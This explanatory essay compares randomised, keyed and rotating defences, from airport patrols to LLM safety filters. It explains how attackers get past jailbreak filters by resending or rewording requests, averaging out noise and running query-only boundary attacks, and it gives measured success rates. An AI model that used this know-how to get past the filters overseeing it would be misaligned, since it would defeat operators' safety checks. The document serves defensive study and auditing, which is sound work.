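
0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29% at the random airport,

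0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26% at the profiling airport.

In the simulations, profiling became worse than random selection once a group required a member to pass four test trips unflagged. When the group can't make test trips, profiling is better if it gives the attacker more than a 6% chance of extra screening. The 75% and 25% figures were arbitrary and the real profile's accuracy was secret, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

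Even on these figures, randomness matters less than the quality of the basic check. Switching from profiling to random selection raises the chance of catching the attacker by three percentage points. Raising the success rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% would add almost 14 points, taking the chance at an airport that selects at random from 29% to 42.8%.

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles airport have used software called ARMOR to randomise where they put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where they send dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR as solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to a set of probabilities, the attacker may study the patrols before acting, and the police are unsure what kind of attacker they face. Officers can override the schedule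 when local conditions require it.

ARMOR treats locations differently because, as *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* explains, the probabilities have to reflect the costs and benefits of each action. Suppose one dog team has to protect two terminals, an attack would do three units of damage at the first and one at the second, and the team stops any attack where it is present. If the team always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and does one unit of damage. An even coin flip is worse than always guarding the first, because an attack there would then do 1.5 units of damage on average. The best plan is to guard the first terminal 75% of the time, which reduces the expected damage to 0.75 units at either terminal.

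ARMOR's long use suggests that police can work with random schedules, but attacks on airports are so rare that the absence of one is weak evidence of how well the schedules deter them.

Random checks deter people only if the chance of punishment is high enough. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004; published in 2006 as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*) compares announced and secret police patrols. Lazear concludes that police should announce their locations when there are few officers, and keep them secret when there are many or when fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding.

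In a simple example, drivers on ten roads each gain $20 from speeding and are fined $100 if a patrol catches them. If one patrol chooses a road at random, the expected fine is $10, so everyone speeds. If the police announce the patrol's location, drivers slow down on that road. With three patrols on random roads, the expected fine rises to $30, so keeping their locations secret stops speeding on all ten roads, while announcing them would stop it on only three.

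Police can also concentrate their effort for short periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional random bursts of heavy enforcement can be part of the best strategy, and find support in Belgian traffic data. The police choose the time or place of each crackdown at random, and concentrate their effort there so that enforcement is heavy enough to deter people while it lasts.

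An automatic filter can easily check every message, but an operator with a few human reviewers has to choose what they check. Suppose a fraudulent payment earns a fraudster $1,000 if reviewers miss it and loses them an account worth $5,000 if reviewers catch it. If reviewers check a random 1% of payments, the fraudster can expect to gain $990 and lose $50, so the checks don't deter the fraud. The operator would do better to announce that reviewers check every payment of a certain type, even though fraudsters would switch to other types. If reviewers could check a random 20% of payments, the expected gain would fall to $800 and the expected loss would rise to $1,000, making this fraud unprofitable for every type of payment.

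## Does randomness survive an attacker who can try again?

Choosing at random between two filters can stop half of all single attempts. That is useful against someone who loses an account or pays a fine after one failure, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal can usually send the message again. If the system makes a new random choice each time, the attacker can keep resending the message until the system picks a filter that lets it through.

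### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a filter stops 70% of attempts, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting through within two tries and a 97% chance within ten. If it stops 99.8%, the chance within 100 tries is still 18%, so an attacker with 100 harmful goals and 100 tries at each could expect to reach about 18 of them.

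The per-draw rate is the share of single attempts that succeed. Coverage is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within a given number of attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured both by making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, with a language model judging whether each reply achieved the goal. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, a defence called SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker still reached 12 of the 100 goals at least once.

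The loss was smaller than 18 because the successes clustered on some of the goals. The unrounded rate was 99.77%, which means 23 of 10,000 attempts succeeded. Spread randomly across the goals, those successes would have reached about 21 of them. But some goals are easier than others, and a second success on the same goal doesn't add to coverage. If ten goals each had a 2% chance per attempt and the other 90 had none, the average would still be 0.2%, but the attacker could expect to reach only about nine goals. The formula gives the highest coverage an attacker can expect for a given average rate, which occurs when all the goals are equally hard.

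Clustering is far stronger with a deterministic filter. On the same model, a fixed classifier called Llama Guard 3 stopped only 95.6% of attempts. By the formula, it should have lost about 99 goals, but it lost 10. The attacker sent the same text on every attempt at a goal, so a text blocked once was almost certain to be blocked again. In a similar test with another model, the classifier passed the text on all 100 attempts for 10 goals, on none for 86, and on some for the other four.

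SAGE therefore let through about one-nineteenth as many harmful answers as the classifier but lost about as many goals. The difference between 12 and 10 lost goals is too small to rank the two. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a similar test of SAGE on Gemma, the number of lost goals fell from 15 to 8, although the per-draw rate barely changed.

Coverage also overstates the harm, because one weak answer is enough for a goal to count as lost. In one set of tests, SAGE lost 67 goals on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 24 produced an answer with practically useful detail. On Gemma, only one of 15 did. It is also unsafe to extrapolate to more attempts. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula that allowed for easy and hard goals, but it predicted 55 lost goals at 100 attempts when they had measured 67, so they drew no conclusion about higher numbers of attempts.

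### Resending the same message

SAGE tells the protected model to judge whether a request is harmful and then answer it in the same response. When the model runs at temperature 1, chance affects each word it writes, so resending a request produces a new judgement as well as a new answer. A defence called SelfDefend has a separate model make the judgement, and that model always runs at temperature zero.

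Zhang and colleagues tested how much a random judgement helps an attacker. For each of 100 goals, they sent one fixed text 100 times with the protected model at temperature 1, then did the same at temperature 0. The table shows how many goals the attacker reached at each setting.

| Protected model | No defence | SAGE (judges itself) | SelfDefend (separate, fixed judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
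| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

At temperature zero, sending a text 100 times is little better than sending it once, because only rounding differences can change the response. This is also true of an unprotected model, so part of the drop has nothing to do with the defence. The first column measures that part. On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of lost goals fell by 14% with no defence, 38% with SelfDefend and 73% with SAGE. On Gemma, it fell by 24%, 19% and 100% respectively.

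The difference between SAGE and SelfDefend is statistically clear on the three smaller models but not on the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. There, SAGE's proportional drop was 27 percentage points bigger than SelfDefend's, with a 95% interval from −7 to +60. Changing the temperature may also alter how willing a model is to comply, and comparing with an unprotected model only partly corrects for this.

A random judge isn't always worse than a fixed one. Even with SAGE at temperature 1, attackers achieved fewer goals against it than against SelfDefend on Gemma, and slightly fewer on Qwen. With sampling turned off, repeating the same text almost never worked against SAGE on those two models, so its judgement was good and the repeated draws were weakening the defence.

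Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the protected model checks its finished answer in a second step. Turning off sampling reduced the number of goals on which the defence failed from 88 to 43 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 58 to 31 on Gemma and from 97 to 77 on Qwen. These drops are proportionally smaller than SAGE's, and the researchers conclude that a defence should not screen and answer in one response. They recommend a separate, deterministic check, but they didn't measure how much delay it would add or how many harmless requests it would block.

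An attacker gains nothing by resending the same text to a deterministic check, but can still try a different one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker got past Llama Guard 3 on 13 goals when repeating one text per goal and on 57 when varying the text. Each new text gets its own verdict, so 100 versions can amount to 100 attempts even though the check isn't random.

How much the attacker gains depends on which differences the classifier is sensitive to. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of producing 100 versions of a request. A gate built on the classifier WildGuard let at least one version through for 93 goals with the first method and 67 with the second. With Llama Guard 3, the second method got more goals through, 86 compared with 53. The researchers tried to undo the first kind of variation by converting each text to a standard form before the check, but all 100 versions still differed.

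### Averaging out the noise

Instead of waiting for a lucky draw, an attacker can look for an input that works on most draws. Suppose a classifier applies a random change t to an image x before scoring it, so its output is f(t(x)). The attacker can't predict the next t, but can sample many of them and estimate the average output. Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image moves the score fastest. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

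∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The attacker can therefore sample several gradients, average them, change the image in the averaged direction, and repeat. Averaging k independent samples divides the noise by √k, so 100 samples reduce it to a tenth. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can do all of this offline.

This method is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many of the defences they examined had seemed strong only because they hid the gradient from the attacker. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that averaging can reduce the accuracy of a classifier defended by random transformations to 0%. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers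 who propose a random defence must now check that it doesn't depend on hidden gradients.

Averaging over the random draws fails if no single input works on most of them. In the game with two filters that miss different messages, every message has at most a 50% chance of getting through, however much the attacker samples. The attacker can still get through by resending a message that one of the filters misses.

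Some newer defences randomise only the scores that a classifier reports. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the classifier's raw scores by one random positive number, drawn anew for each query. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the reported confidence does. If the classifier would have given "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, doubling the raw scores makes this 69% and 31%, while halving them makes it 55% and 45%. An attacker who makes a small change to the image and sees the confidence fall can't tell whether the change helped or the random number was low.

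Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who sends each image k times and averages the scores. The attack always succeeded against the undefended classifier. The table gives its success rate for two ranges of the random number.

| Queries averaged (k) | Random number from 0.5 to 10 | Random number from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% |
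| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% |

The last three rows come from a separate test with half as many images, which may explain part of the jump between 10 and 25. Successful attacks with k = 100 took about 2,000 queries on average, compared with about 115 against the undefended classifier in a related test. The defence left about a quarter of the images safe. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated observations could remove the effect of the randomness, but say the extra queries would also make the attack easier to detect.

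Averaging may not be the best attack. The defence multiplies every raw score by the same number, which leaves the ratio between any two gaps in the scores unchanged. A classifier with ten classes therefore reveals some exact information in every reply, but the paper's adaptive tests cover only averaging.

The argument for random scores is based partly on the failure of AAA, a deterministic defence that distorts scores along a fixed curve. Dashtbani and colleagues designed an attack around that curve and raised the attack success rate from 46% to 81%. They take this as evidence that defenders benefit from randomness. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke AAA in much the same way but proposed a different deterministic curve.

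Fu and colleagues' defence alters the reported gap between the top two scores, which an attacker tries to shrink until the top class changes. When the true gap shrinks, the reported gap also shrinks under the defence's "high" formula but grows under its "low" formula. The two formulas alternate over narrow bands of the true gap, so the attacker can't easily tell which one produced a given score. They also analysed a version that picks the high formula at random with probability p.

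They rejected the random version because an attacker can send the same image until both possible scores have appeared. The larger score comes from the high formula, which is a reliable guide to the true gap. The expected number of queries is easy to derive:

1. The first query always shows one of the two scores.
2. With probability p, that score is the high one, and the low one then takes an average of 1/(1 − p) more queries to appear.
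3. With probability 1 − p, the first score is the low one, and the high one takes an average of 1/p more queries.

The total is

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1,

which is 3 for a fair coin. Fu and colleagues print 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives 5, so the attack is even cheaper than they say. Making one formula rare raises the cost to about 10 queries at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. However, the curve then becomes smoother and easier to beat in other ways. With the deterministic version, the same image always gets the same score, and sending it again tells the attacker nothing.

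The experiments don't test this advantage, because none of the four attacks sent the same image more than once to compare its scores. Against the most damaging of the four, the deterministic version kept 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% accuracy on three classifiers, and the random version kept 61.3%, 66.6% and 82.2%. These figures may also overstate how robust both versions are, because a better attack on the defence may exist. On the first classifier, the attack that did best against the defence left an undefended classifier with 58.1% accuracy, while a standard attack left it with 1.6%.

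Both defences are for classifiers that report scores, and a safety filter that returns only "allow" or "block" already hides its scores. Adding noise to such a filter could let an attacker recover some of that hidden information. Suppose two versions of a harmful message both score above the threshold, but one is closer to it. A deterministic filter blocks both, so the attacker can't tell which is closer. If noise lets the closer one through 30% of the time and the other 10%, about 100 attempts with each would usually reveal the difference, and the attacker could keep refining the closer one.

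In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that a defence should avoid randomness where possible if attackers may know its inner workings. They identify a deployment problem that makes randomised defences less secure than their deterministic versions. They also find that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and doesn't weaken one that is truly robust.

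### Putting the noise to a vote

Noise is more useful when the defender does the averaging. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds different random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and uses the majority result. If the majority is large, a small change to the input can't reverse the result, because the noisy copies of the changed input would be mostly the same as before.

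Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formula for how large a change the vote can withstand:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts each share to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.64. For a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, an attacker could shift every value by about 0.012, or three steps on the usual 256-step scale, without changing the result.

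The guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within that distance, even one who knows the classifier and the amount of noise. Averaging over the noise doesn't help such an attacker, because the guarantee is already about the average. But the guarantee depends on estimating the vote shares from a finite number of copies. To show with 99.9% confidence that the winning class has at least 99% of the vote, a defender needs 688 copies that all agree.

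The guarantee covers only the stability of a classifier's decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the guarantee means only that the classifier will also be wrong about every nearby input. If a safety filter's vote allows a harmful message, there can be a valid guarantee that small changes won't get the message blocked. Cullen and colleagues add that an input can have a guarantee even after an attacker has altered it, and that attackers can use published guarantees to guide their search.

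A large vote also removes nearly all the randomness from the verdict, even though the noise is new each time. If a filter blocks each noisy copy of a harmful message 70% of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies lets the message through about once in 77,000 attempts, so an attacker who tries 1,000 times has only a 1.3% chance of success. As with a vote across fixed random seeds, if the filter passes most noisy copies of a message, the vote will pass that message almost every time. An auditor can therefore usually reproduce the vote's verdicts, and an attacker can reuse its misses, much as with a deterministic filter.

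Defenders can get a similar guarantee with no noise at all. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose design limits how fast their scores can change. If moving the input by a distance d can move the scores by at most L × d, the top class can't change until the input has moved at least

(top score − second score) / (L√2),

with ordinary straight-line distance for both inputs and scores. One run of the classifier supplies both scores, and the guarantee is certain rather than probable. The drawback is that developers have to build and train the network for this purpose, whereas smoothing works with any existing classifier.

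*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) applies the voting idea to chatbots. Its defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. It is suited to stopping attacks that add a string of odd characters to a request, because changing a few characters often breaks the string but leaves the request itself readable.

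SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its added string have changed. If each copy of the prompt has an 80% chance of having that many changed, a majority of 11 copies will defeat the attack 98.8% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small share of the changed strings to still work. If that share is 10%, each copy defeats the attack at least 72% of the time, and a majority does so at least 94.2% of the time.

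These percentages are for a single vote, but an attacker can try again. A 1.2% chance of success per vote could become 69% over 100 votes, and a 5.8% chance could become 99.7%. Using 101 copies would make the first risk negligible, but the operator would have to run the model 101 times for every message.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that still work after a few characters change. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that if the harmful content isn't concentrated in a fragile string, the result depends on how the model itself responds. For example, a harmful request in ordinary words is usually still understandable with a few typos.

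SemanticSmooth, a related defence, rewords the whole request instead of changing characters. It makes five paraphrases and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses to them are harmful. With five votes, the result still depends a lot on chance. If each vote had a 60% chance of going against the request, the majority would allow it 32% of the time.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SemanticSmooth reduced the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. But after 100 attempts per goal, the attacker had reached 93 goals on Llama and 92 on Qwen, compared with 95 and 96 without the defence. The defence worked better on Gemma, where it cut the number of goals reached from 97 to 54. These results may overstate its effect, because the researchers gave its internal judge the plain version of each request, which a real operator wouldn't have.

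## Do secret keys and changing filters keep attackers out?

An attacker can resend a message that a randomised filter has blocked, because the filter may let it through on another try. A keyed filter decides using only the message and a secret key, so resending the same message under the same key gives the same verdict and reveals nothing new.

The key also makes a stolen copy of the filter less useful. Suppose a filter uses its key to choose one of ten classifiers for each message. A thief who has all ten but not the key can search offline for a message that gets past three of them, but that message has only a 30% chance of getting past the real filter. To be certain of getting through, the thief has to find a message that gets past all ten.

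### Keyed hash functions

Secret keys already protect a lot of everyday software from an attack called hash flooding. A hash table lets a program find stored items quickly. A hash function computes a slot number from each item, and the program puts the item in that slot. If an attacker sends thousands of items that all belong in the same slot, the program has to look through the earlier ones each time it adds another, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the work.

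In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) attacked Bro, a security system that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. They could work out in advance where Bro would store each item, and they chose the traffic they sent it accordingly. The attack used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, and after six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. As a remedy, they proposed universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family, and found that it could be about as fast as ordinary hashing.

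Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel J. Bernstein later designed *SipHash*, a keyed hash function that is fast on the short inputs that hash tables handle. Python's *PEP 456* lists Ruby, Perl, Rust, Redis and FreeBSD among the software that uses it.

A secret key doesn't help if the same attack works whatever the key is, as Cheung (2026) explains in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*. Node.js, which is widely used to run web servers, hashed most text with a secret seed but hashed short strings of digits without one. About 2 MB of chosen digits could make a powerful laptop hang for half a minute. One possible repair was to multiply each number by one secret number and add another, but numbers that collided before would still collide. For example, in a table with ten slots that files each number under its last digit, 14, 24 and 34 share a slot.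 Multiplying each by 3 and adding 7 gives 49, 79 and 109, which also share a slot. The same happens with any other pair of secrets, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. Three rounds of more thorough mixing did much better in Cheung's tests, because a change anywhere in the input then affected the whole output.

Sometimes the secret is missing by accident. NVD's *CVE-2025-27209 Detail*, an entry in a US government database of software flaws, describes a version of Node.js in which attackers could produce collisions "even without knowing the hash-seed". Cheung traces the flaw to a configuration gap that left some constants fixed in the code. An auditor of a keyed filter should therefore check that the key is random and that changing it changes the filter's verdicts.

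Cheung's design assumes that attackers can't see the hash values. But attackers can usually see a safety filter's verdicts, which makes the filter harder to protect.

### An attacker who sees the answers

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) studies this harder case. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as the email addresses a company accepts mail from. It accepts every address in the set, but to save memory it also wrongly accepts a small share, ε, of other addresses. If the company uses the filter to keep out spam, each wrongly accepted address is a miss.

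The usual guarantee on ε applies to an address chosen without any knowledge of the filter's internal state. But a spammer can open email accounts, watch which messages arrive, and use the results to choose the next address. After a short series of tests, the spammer might be able to predict many addresses that the filter will accept.

Naor and Yogev define security against such an attacker as a game. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes this game as part of the first major model of attacks on Bloom filters. The attacker chooses the set, asks the filter about t addresses one after another, and then must name a new address that the filter will wrongly accept. The filter is secure if the attacker wins with probability at most ε, which is no better than a blind guess.

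Naor and Yogev show how to make any Bloom filter secure in this sense, with a negligible increase in ε:

1. The operator picks a secret key for a cipher that turns each address into another, random-looking one.
2. The operator encrypts every address in the set and stores the results in an ordinary Bloom filter.
3. When a message arrives, the filter encrypts the sender's address with the same key and looks up the result.

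The proof first assumes that the cipher is perfectly random. A new address then becomes a random one unrelated to the earlier queries, so the earlier answers don't help an attacker predict the filter's verdict. A real cipher only looks random. But if an attacker did noticeably better against the real filter than against one with a random cipher, anyone could use the attack to tell the two ciphers apart, which is infeasible if the real cipher is secure.

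The guarantee holds even if the attacker obtains everything in the filter's memory except the key. The secure version ran essentially as fast as an insecure one when it used the encryption instructions built into ordinary processors. Naor and Yogev also prove that a memory-saving Bloom filter can't resist efficient attackers without some cryptography, even if it makes new random choices for every query.

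The key doesn't lower the basic error rate. If ε is 1%, a spammer who keeps trying new addresses will find an accepted one after about 100 attempts on average, and can then keep using it. Finding ten takes about 1,000 attempts, because the key keeps the first nine from making the tenth easier to find. Lowd and Meek's spam filters had no such protection. A company with enough memory could instead store the full list of addresses, which produces no wrong acceptances and needs no key.

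This design doesn't work directly for a text classifier. A Bloom filter only has to recognise exact matches, so it still works when the addresses are encrypted. A text classifier has to give similar results for messages with similar meanings, and encryption would hide the meaning. The classifier's operator has to use the key for something else, such as choosing between classifiers, and Naor and Yogev's guarantee doesn't cover that use.

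### The same errors every time

A filter that always gives the same verdict on an input also repeats its mistakes. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) accept this trade-off in *ADS-C*, a defence meant to stop people from training a copy of an image classifier on its answers. An attacker could use such a copy as a surrogate for the original. ADS-C distorts the probabilities that the classifier reports, but normally limits the distortion so that the top answer never changes. An optional setting removes this limit for a random share of images, which makes some of their top answers wrong.

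ADS-C uses a fixed seed to choose which images to distort heavily, so it treats a given image the same way every time. An attacker therefore learns nothing new by sending the image repeatedly and averaging the replies.

When the researchers lifted the limit for 10% of images at a high distortion strength, the classifier's accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Anyone who submits one of the affected images gets the same wrong answer every time. Ullah and Khojasteh consider this "arguably preferable to nondeterministic answers" and point out that an attacker can't identify the errors without access to the original classifier.

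The defence does less for a filter that only answers "allow" or "block". A person copying such a filter sees only its top answers, which the defence doesn't change if the limit is always in force. Lifting the limit for 10% of images reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on top answers by 8.5 points, from 47.0% to 38.5%, but the owner's model lost 6.4 points.

Permanent errors are also more serious in a safety filter than in an image classifier. Suppose a randomised filter lets a certain harmful message through 1% of the time. A keyed version with the same average would let it through for about one key in a hundred, but under any of those keys, every user who sent the message would succeed. Similarly, a customer whose harmless message was blocked couldn't get it through by resending it.

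### Getting around the key

When a filter's verdict depends on a secret key and the exact text, resending the same message doesn't help an attacker, but small changes to it might. If a message gets past the filter with 30% of keys, adding a space or changing one character may give the attacker a new 30% chance. Trying ten such versions would then work as well as sending one message ten times to a randomised filter.

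An operator can make this harder by putting messages in a common form before applying the key, for example by converting them to lower case and removing extra spaces. This step merges trivial variants but not paraphrases, and a similar step failed to merge any of Zhang and colleagues' disguised requests.

Tool calls are easier to standardise because they have only a few fields. Suppose a bank has enough staff to review 20% of payments to new payees and uses a secret key to choose which ones. If the choice depends on the whole call, a fraudster can change the amount by one cent to get another chance to avoid review. If it depends only on the payee's account number, the fraudster needs a new account for each new chance. But payments to 80% of accounts will then go unreviewed until the bank changes the key, and a fraudster who finds one of these accounts can keep using it.

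The key can also leak. An employee might copy it, or the operator might have to put it in software on customers' devices, where someone can extract it. Anyone with the key and a copy of the filter can search offline for inputs that get past it, just as they could with an unkeyed filter. The operator can replace the key, but has to notice the leak first.

Attackers don't always need to learn the secret. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight describe "deputy attacks", which trick a protected program into applying its own secret to the attacker's data. Anyone who can query a keyed filter can do something similar, since the filter applies its key to whatever they send. Query limits and account bans therefore matter as much for a keyed filter as for an unkeyed one.

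### Changing the secret after every guess

An operator can also use a moving-target defence, changing the secret regularly so that anything an attacker learns soon goes out of date. A well-studied example is address-space randomisation, in which the operating system picks a new random location in memory for a program's code when the program starts. Many attacks on software require knowing that location.

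Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server whose code could be in any of 65,536 positions. Each wrong guess crashed part of the server, but its replacement used the same position, so the attacker could try the positions one by one. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

Changing the position after every guess at most doubles the expected number of guesses this attack needs.

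If the position stays fixed, the attacker never repeats a guess. The right answer is equally likely to be first, second or anywhere else in the list, so the expected number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 = 32,768.5.

If the position changes after every guess, each guess has a 1/N chance of being right whatever came before. Let E be the expected number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − 1/N is then back at the start, so

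E = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E,

which gives E = N = 65,536.

An attacker who makes 65,536 guesses always succeeds against a fixed position, but fails about 37% of the time against a changing one. Still, if each guess took as long as before, changing the position would just double the average length of an attack, from about three and a half minutes to about seven.

A larger secret helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 random bits available instead of 16, giving about 17 million times as many positions. At the speed of their attack, an average search would take about 115 years. Slowing the attacker down also helps. If a monitor shuts the server down after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can stay below the limit with nine guesses a minute, but an average search of the 16-bit secret then takes two and a half days. However, the monitor also lets anyone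 who can crash the server ten times in a minute take it offline.

Larger secrets also need careful implementation. Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues examined how much the placement of objects in memory varies on Linux, macOS and Windows. They describe real systems as having weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

Changing the secret has a larger effect on attacks that learn it piece by piece. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte secret, where each byte has 256 possible values. There are about 4.3 billion possible secrets, but an attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. If the secret changes after every 100 guesses, the attacker has to start again each time, and the chance of success within 1,024 guesses falls from 100% to about 0.9%. An attacker who kept guessing would still reach a 90% chance after about 250,000 guesses. Changing the secret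 after every four guesses would raise the number of guesses needed for that chance to about 40 billion.

A system can change its secret often and still run at a practical speed. Evans and colleagues cite one that changed its secret every 100 milliseconds and ran programs 14% slower on average. But changing the secret doesn't stop an attack that doesn't depend on the secret. For example, if an agent's gate allows payments to any known payee, it will allow a diverted payment to one of them whatever the key is.

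### When a miss works on the next version

Searches for messages that fool a classifier also proceed step by step, and the UK AI Security Institute's query-only attack took hundreds of thousands of steps. Replacing the classifier partway through may not ruin the search, because a message that fools one classifier may also fool its replacement. Changing a memory address is more disruptive because the attacker can infer almost nothing about the new address from the old one.

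Let t be the probability that a miss found on filter A also gets past filter B. If the operator picks A or B at random for each message, a single attempt succeeds with probability

½ × 1 + ½ × t = (1 + t)/2.

The attacker can also resend the message. All n attempts fail only if the miss doesn't transfer and the operator happens to pick B every time, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − t)/2ⁿ.

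The table compares this with other ways of using the two filters when t is 40%. It assumes that slightly changing the text triggers a new keyed choice but doesn't change either filter's verdict.

| Operator's method | One attempt | Ten attempts, identical text | Ten attempts, slightly varied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick A or B at random for each message | 70% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
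| Use a key and the text to pick A or B | 70% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Replace A with B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Run both and block if either blocks | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Replacing A with B protects the operator better than mixing the two, as long as A doesn't come back. If the operator alternates between them every week, the attacker only has to wait a week. Replacement is also weaker against an attacker who has saved several inputs that A missed. If each of five such inputs has an independent 40% chance of getting past B, at least one will get through 92% of the time.

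Running both filters on every message gives the same protection without a schedule or a secret, but it needs more computing power and causes more false alarms. Evans and colleagues describe a similar design for ordinary software, in which several variants of a program receive the same input and any difference in their behaviour is a sign of attack. A filter's operator could likewise investigate messages on which A and B disagree, though they will also disagree about some innocent ones.

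The value of t also determines how long a miss lasts when the filter is replaced regularly. If each new version independently has probability t of letting the miss through, the miss works on 1/(1 − t) versions on average, counting the one where the attacker found it. That is fewer than two versions if t is 40%, but ten if t is 90%. Real misses probably last longer than this, because a message that has already got past several versions is likely to get past most of them.

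Retraining a classifier with only a new random seed may leave t high, since Fenaux and colleagues' attacks transferred better between classifiers with similar training. An operator who wants a low t therefore needs versions that differ in more than their seeds, and some of those may be less accurate. The operator can measure t for known misses by testing them on each new version before release. An attacker can also test misses on old versions and keep only those that work on several.

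Anthropic has preliminary evidence that serving one of two similarly trained classifiers at random "may improve robustness", although each is vulnerable on its own. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's paper on its query-only attack, reports this finding.

One possible reason is that random switching makes the attack's search less reliable. The attack makes many small changes to its text and uses the allow-or-block answers to decide which to keep. With two classifiers, a useless change can look like an improvement because more of its tests happened to go to the more lenient one. The attacker could repeat each test to average out the randomness, but that takes more queries and triggers more blocks, which the operator may notice.

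The paper gives no figures for this effect, and Davies and colleagues didn't test their attack on highly random classifiers. A pool also may not stop a miss that the attacker already has. If the miss works on one of the two classifiers, the attacker can probably get it through by resending it a few times.

Anthropic also suggests improving the classifiers themselves. Training them on successful attack texts may help them detect new attacks. Classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity instead of the text may also be harder to attack this way.

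### What rotation costs an auditor

Each new version of a filter needs its own tests, because results for one version are weak evidence of what the next will miss. It takes about 300 tests to show with 95% confidence that the average miss rate is below 1%, so a filter that the operator replaces every week needs about 15,600 tests a year. A filter with a higher miss rate still has up to a 5% chance of passing each week's tests. To be 95% confident in all 52 results together, the auditor needs about 690 tests per version, or about 36,000 a year.

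Replay also takes more work. The operator has to archive every version with its key, serving software and hardware details, and record which version classified each message. Storing 52 copies of a classifier is easy, but keeping old software and chips working may not be. If the operator picks classifiers from a pool instead of changing them on a schedule, the date alone won't identify the right one, so every log entry has to include the version.

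Shacham and colleagues note similar problems with randomised software, which is harder to debug and support. They also mention an earlier proposal to rebuild programs regularly with new memory layouts, which interfered with security tools that detect tampering by checking for changed files. An auditor who compares the deployed filter with an approved copy would have the same difficulty and need a separate approved copy for every scheduled change.

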